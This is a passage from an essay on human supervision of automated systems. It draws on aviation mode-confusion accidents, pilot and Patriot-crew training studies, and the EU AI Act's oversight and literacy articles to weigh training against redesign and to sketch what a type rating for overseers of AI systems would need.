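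The officer in turn depends on the radiologists, whose corrections are probably the main source of the failure rates. If the system fails on 30% of some kind of scan and the radiologists catch only half of those failures, the recorded failure rate will be 15%. The officer will then tell the radiologists that the system is safer than it is, and they may look less closely. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. Such targets would also lower the recorded failure rate, since a radiologist who approves everything reports no errors.

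Dividing oversight between two roles can also weaken responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that neither of two designated overseers would feel fully responsible. The safety officer's job also involves long periods of passive monitoring, which people do poorly, as the experiments on pilots showed. Radiologists who spend their days correcting reports may lose some of the skill that qualified them for the role.

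Gaube and colleagues also worked through examples from air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises show that an organisation can describe the roles clearly, but not that a radiologist and a safety officer would catch more errors than two radiologists. A hospital would need that comparison before paying for the new post.

The arrangement also needs a domain expert who can keep up. Gaube and colleagues think real-time oversight may be infeasible when several AI agents interact. If an AI system does work that nobody available can judge, nobody can fill the radiologist's role. An organisation could still compare earlier outputs with what eventually happened, such as whether a patient recovered or a forecast came true. That would give it a failure rate to use in future, but too late to help anyone who had already relied on wrong outputs.

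## Is the remedy to train overseers or to redesign the system?

The right remedy depends on why supervision failed. Training can help people who misunderstand a system or don't know what to look for, but it can't help them see a state that no display shows or expect a function nobody has told them about. In those cases the maker has to change the system, or at least disclose how it works. Airlines keep aircraft for decades, so they often have to rely on training, although the evidence that it works is thin.

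### A "simple but complete" mental model

In his 2000 talk, Mumaw described a Boeing programme to improve what pilots learn about automation. Boeing had concluded that pilots picked up a limited set of procedures but had no framework for working out what the system would do. Courses for pilots new to automated aircraft concentrated on how to operate the automation and neglected why a mode existed or when to use it. Airlines expected pilots to learn the rest on the job, with no teacher and little feedback. The automation's rules were so complex that its behaviour could seem inconsistent.

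Boeing wanted to give pilots a "simple but complete" mental model instead. It started with one problem, managing the aircraft's climb and descent, on the 757 and 767 with one version of the flight management system. The material had three linked levels:

- **Task**, such as starting a descent early. The pilot learns which choices matter and where the traps are.
- **Mode**, such as flight level change. The pilot learns why the mode exists, how it works, when to use it and how it can lead a crew into trouble.
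- **Concept**, such as the descent path that the computer calculates. One idea at this level can explain several quirks at the levels above.

Pilots would start with a practical task and follow pointers from it to more abstract material. Mumaw recommended that they practice on a desktop simulator by choosing a mode for a given situation, setting it up with guidance and then discussing the wider lesson.

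Thirteen years later, the pilot of Asiana flight 214 selected flight level change with the altitude window set above the aircraft's altitude. He was flying a 777, which Boeing's material did not cover, so it might not have helped him. Boeing was also writing only material for airlines to build into their own courses. The plan included a test of whether the material improved pilots' performance, but Mumaw had no results to report.

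Mauro and colleagues propose a more compact approach, in which pilots can do without the engineering details but should know what each mode controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it will do when it reaches the target or fails to. The table applies these four questions to two of the autothrottle modes on the Asiana flight.

| Question | Speed mode | Hold mode |
|---|---|---|
| What is it controlling? | Engine thrust | Nothing: the thrust levers stay where the pilot leaves them |
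| From what data? | The measured airspeed | None |
| Towards what target? | The airspeed the crew selected | None |
| What follows? | It keeps adjusting thrust to hold that speed | It stays dormant, even if the aircraft becomes too slow |

A pilot who had the right-hand column in mind would have known that only he was controlling the speed. But an Asiana instructor remembered teaching this point, so knowing the answers in a classroom may not be enough.

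Mauro and colleagues argue against a cheaper kind of training, in which airlines teach pilots a few procedures and tell them to stick to those. This makes the automation seem simpler, but leaves pilots without an explanation when a situation falls outside the procedures. Their questionnaire doesn't show that deeper training would work better, since the source of pilots' training made no detectable difference. They reasonably take this as a sign that current training is inadequate, but the four-part scheme still needs a trial.

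### An hour of training in monitoring

*The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance* (Billman, Mumaw and colleagues, 2021) does report a trial, though of a different kind of training. The participants were 19 first officers from a major US airline, all qualified on the Boeing 737, with a median of 7,000 flying hours. Each spent about an hour in a simulator as the monitoring pilot, an hour in training and another hour in the simulator.

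The captain beside each participant was secretly working for the researchers. He made scripted mistakes, such as selecting the wrong mode or calling for flaps when the aircraft was flying too fast, and left the participant to notice them. Other problems came from air traffic control or the instruments, including a wrong altimeter setting and a false glideslope. There were 15 such events in all. The researchers scored each response from 1 (clearly unacceptable) to 4 (ideal), using actions they had specified in advance.

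The training taught a general cycle for monitoring rather than the 737's modes. Pilots decide what they most need to know about the flight, find the evidence and compare it with what they expected, then work out whether anyone needs to act. They applied this cycle to the flight they had just made and to a video of another pilot at work. The slides also stressed that pilots should tell their crewmate what they notice.

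The average score rose from 2.80 before the training to 3.23 after (*p* = .004). Thirteen pilots improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. The pilots dealt successfully with 80 events before the training and 103 after it, out of just over 140 planned each time. Their successful responses were not reliably faster, averaging 103 seconds before the training and 97 after. Pilots with more flying hours tended to score lower before the training, but this could have been chance.

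The experiment had no control group, so nobody knows how much pilots would have improved from an extra hour in the simulator alone. They also flew with the same captain again, and after an hour of his mistakes they had good reason to watch him closely, with or without training. The second session followed almost immediately, so the experiment could not show whether the benefit would last.

A breakdown of the scores is another reason for caution. Ten pilots flew into Washington Dulles before the training and Las Vegas after it, and the other nine flew them in the reverse order. Each airport had its own set of events.

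| Events | Pilots who had not yet had the training | Pilots who had |
|---|---|---|
| Dulles (8 events) | 2.51 | 3.28 |
| Las Vegas (7 events) | 3.17 | 3.19 |

At Las Vegas, trained and untrained pilots scored almost the same, so nearly all the difference comes from Dulles. Each row compares two different groups of pilots, and those who flew into Dulles first may have been weaker. The groups are also so small that the pattern could be chance. Billman and colleagues call the improvement modest, and it supports at most a larger trial with a control group.

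### Patriot crews

Some of the strongest claims for specialised training concern the US Army's Patriot missile system. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what led up to this. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s and led the Army's effort to improve its operators' vigilance after the shootdowns.

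The F-18 was lost to a mode error. After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second look before anything was fired, so units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. Radar interference then produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But because the system was in automatic mode with a target already on the screen, any launcher that became ready would fire at once, and one did. There was no ballistic missile where the system had sent the interceptor, and the interceptor's seeker detected the F-18 instead.

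The director either had not known the units were in automatic mode or had forgotten what that meant. The precaution had also made the error easier, because returning a launcher to ready was now the last step before firing. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Hawley argues that supervising a nearly autonomous system is a different job from controlling a system by hand, and that the Army had not prepared its crews for it. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system", because the operators have no basis for disagreeing with it.

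The Army has since changed the training, and crews now practise with incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to query the system's identification of a target. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop module meant to familiarise less experienced launch crews with complex cases. But Hawley reports that the courses are not much longer and still fall short of what research on expertise suggests for such a complicated job.

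He also doubts that training can be enough, an unusual admission from someone who spent years trying to improve the operators. He writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work, because people are so bad at staying vigilant and keeping track of the wider situation. His account is one insider's judgement and doesn't compare crews with more and less training. But it isn't hindsight, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper.

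### The case for redesign

Hawley also faults the machine. Patriot's automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing. It gives an operator few points at which to influence what it does, and training can't add more.

Researchers who favour redesign argue that if pilots with thousands of hours keep making the same mistake, the system probably requires something people can't reliably do. Degani and Heymann concluded that an autopilot's display had to change because pilots could not see the altitude that determined what the autopilot would do next. Woods and Sarter put much of the blame for automation surprises on weak feedback.

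Barshi and colleagues want designers to look for such problems before an aircraft flies by comparing a model of the machine with a model of the pilot's understanding of it, as Degani and colleagues did for the autopilot. Where the pilot could not predict what the machine would do, designers could add a prominent mode label or an alert, or cover the gap in training.

Mumaw has supported both training and redesign. In 2000 he presented better training as the short-term remedy and new displays as the longer-term one, because a new display would take years to reach aircraft already in service. By 2021 he had published a proposal for an "interpreter display" to eliminate mode confusion.

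Mauro and colleagues argue, however, that designers can't make the automation itself much simpler, because it has to fly the aircraft in a complicated, changing environment with little help from the crew. Redesign may produce better interfaces, but they think most of the complexity will remain.

More information on the screen won't necessarily help either. The 747-400 pilots in the eye-tracking experiment rarely remarked on false mode labels, even when they had looked at them. Showing the consequence of a mode might work better than adding another label. For the autopilot that climbs away from its target, the display could warn that the aircraft has no altitude at which to level off. The pilot would not need to remember the rule or notice one abbreviation among several.

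Such ideas need testing, because plausible changes to a display can fail. Billman and colleagues tested one alongside their training. Some instructors prefer the monitoring pilot to check a wide range of instruments during an automatic approach. The researchers expected pilots to do this more with the flight director, the guidance symbol on the main display, switched off. Each pilot flew half the flights with it on and half with it off. On the final approach, pilots spent 49% of the time looking at the main display with the symbol off and 41% with it on, the opposite of the prediction, although the difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = .056). Across the 15 events, the symbol made no difference to pilots' performance, but none of the events fell during the final approach, where it was supposed to matter most.

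This experiment tested the removal of one symbol, not a display built to explain the automation. At least one result on such displays for AI is encouraging: people judge a chatbot's drift better when they can see some of the activity inside the model.

### What the Lion Air crew could not have known

The 737 MAX is the clearest example of the limits of a supervisor's skill. MCAS, the program that pushed down the nose of Lion Air flight 610, ran only when the flaps were up. It also relied on a sensor on the left side of the aircraft, which was giving a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The crew knew neither fact, because they did not know that MCAS existed.

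Barshi and colleagues' reconstruction shows how much it would have helped the crew to know that MCAS operates only when the flaps are up. The crew raised the flaps after takeoff, as they normally would, and shortly afterwards MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain had the flaps partly extended again, which kept MCAS from reactivating, and corrected the trim. But someone then raised the flaps once more, and MCAS reactivated. The researchers conclude that the flight could have landed safely if the crew had left the flaps extended.

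The captain had therefore found the solution, extending the flaps, without knowing it. He could in principle have noticed that the trouble started when the flaps went up and stopped when they came out, but he also had to attend to the stall warning and contradictory alerts. A sentence in the manual could have told him what to do with the flaps. He could not have learned this by practicing on earlier 737s, because they did not behave this way.

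Mauro and colleagues' four questions would have exposed the problem if anyone had been able to answer them. Asking what data MCAS used would have led to the single faulty sensor, and asking what it did next would have shown that it could push the nose down again after each correction. But pilots can ask these questions only about functions they know about.

Despite this disclosure, another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed less than five months later, in March 2019, after MCAS activated. According to Barshi and colleagues, that crew supposedly knew about MCAS and had received a reminder of how to disable it. Authorities around the world then grounded the aircraft. The crash shows the danger of leaving a hazardous design in place and expecting a briefing to make up for it. One crash can't show how much knowing about MCAS helped, however, especially since it is uncertain how well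 the crew understood the system.

### A rating for each aircraft

Aviation law already treats knowledge of a particular machine as a separate qualification. To fly for an airline, a pilot needs a licence and a type rating for each type of large aircraft. Each rating requires a course on that type and a practical test, usually in a simulator. The first officers in Billman and colleagues' experiment typically held ratings for three types besides the 737. The pilot flying Asiana flight 214 was an experienced captain but still had to qualify on the 777.

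A type rating covers flying the aircraft by hand as well as managing its automation, so it tests more than supervision. It also doesn't guarantee full understanding, since some 737-300 pilots could not explain how to stop at 40 knots. Its value depends on where regulators draw the line between types. The 737 MAX counted as the same type as the previous 737, so pilots already rated on that aircraft did not need a new rating.

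### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of a type rating. It divides the work between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Three articles deal with what people need to know:

| Article | Who has the duty | What the duty is | Knowledge it concerns | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff | General knowledge of AI, suited to the person and the use | Since February 2025, with new wording since July 2026 |
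| 14 | Provider | Design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively | Mainly system-specific understanding | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them | "Competence", without saying in what | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

*Article 14*, on the European Commission's site, is mostly about design. The provider must supply a suitable interface, and must build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. The provider must also deliver the system in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limitations, notice unexpected performance and interpret its output correctly. That form must also let them override the output, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

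That describes system-specific understanding well, but the provider only has to make such understanding possible. An aircraft manufacturer could meet a similar duty by supplying clear displays and an accurate manual, without ensuring that any given pilot had learned from them.

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act (European Commission site) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". For an AI system that ranks job applicants, this could mean experience in recruitment, knowledge of the errors the system makes, or both. *Recital 91* (ai-act-law.eu) describes the competence as "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy, training and authority". Recitals help people interpret a law but don't add duties. This one emphasizes knowledge of AI and doesn't mention the ability to do the task, although "in particular" allows for it.

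Of the three articles, Article 14 comes closest to demanding domain competence, in a special rule for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. A deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have each verified it. Someone who verifies a match has to do part of the system's task, by judging whether two images show the same person. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate.

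An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (2026), weakened the wording of Article 4. *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, by the law firm CMS, describes the original duty as ensuring a "sufficient level of AI literacy", without compulsory exams or certificates. The amended article, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, requires providers and deployers only to "take measures to support the development" of literacy, and states that they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. A type rating, by contrast, certifies that a named person has reached a set standard.

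The EU's explanation in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is that strict literacy duties did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. That is reasonable for a firm whose staff use a chatbot to draft emails. It is less persuasive for someone who oversees a system that affects people's health or livelihood, but Articles 14 and 26 are supposed to cover those cases.

The same law kept the text of those two articles but postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply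 by 2 August 2030.

The European Commission also has to issue guidelines on how to apply both articles, which could settle what "competence" means. Someone will then have to check whether overseers have it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) includes among the requirements of effective oversight that overseers properly understand the system's capacities and limitations and remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. A certificate of attendance wouldn't show that an overseer meets either requirement.

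### What a type rating for an AI system would need

Anyone setting up such a rating would have to define a type by more than the model's name. The definition would have to include the model's version, the tools it can use, its permission settings and the kind of work it does, since all of these affect how it behaves.

A course for overseers would need to teach how the system behaves. For an aircraft, the manufacturer can list the modes and their rules. The nearest equivalent for an AI system would be a record of how often it fails at each kind of task, what its typical errors look like, and what it can do without asking. To produce that record, someone competent in the domain would have to grade many outputs.

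The test would have to measure whether candidates catch errors, not whether they can describe the system. It could be modeled on Billman and colleagues' experiment, with realistic work, problems inserted at known points and a list of acceptable responses written beforehand. Most of the outputs would have to be correct, or a candidate could pass by rejecting everything.

Such a test can't be very short. Suppose it contains ten errors and candidates must catch at least nine. Someone who catches 95% of errors on average would pass 91% of the time, but someone who catches only 70% would still pass 15% of the time. If one in ten of the system's outputs is wrong, a test with ten errors needs about 100 outputs, which would take more than eight hours to check at five minutes each. Examiners could shorten the test by making errors much more common than in real work, but that would also make them easier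 to catch.

Training overseers would be manageable if the system stayed the same. One course on an airliner can serve a pilot for years. After each update to an AI model, domain experts would have to grade new outputs before anyone could revise the record of failures, the course and the test errors. The developer might replace the model again before the new course was ready.

Regulators could require a new rating only after a large change, and a short course on the differences after smaller ones. The AI Act's exemption for older systems similarly ends when their design changes significantly, but that rule determines whether the law covers the system, not whether its overseers need retraining. It is also hard to predict which changes will matter to the supervisor. On the 737 MAX, the manufacturer and the regulator treated a new function as too minor to tell pilots about.

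An organisation could instead keep using the version its overseers had trained on, if the developer still offered it. That would protect what they had learned, but the organisation would miss any improvements in newer versions. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October 2026, so a team that had stayed with the March version would have given up half of the tasks the newer agents could complete.
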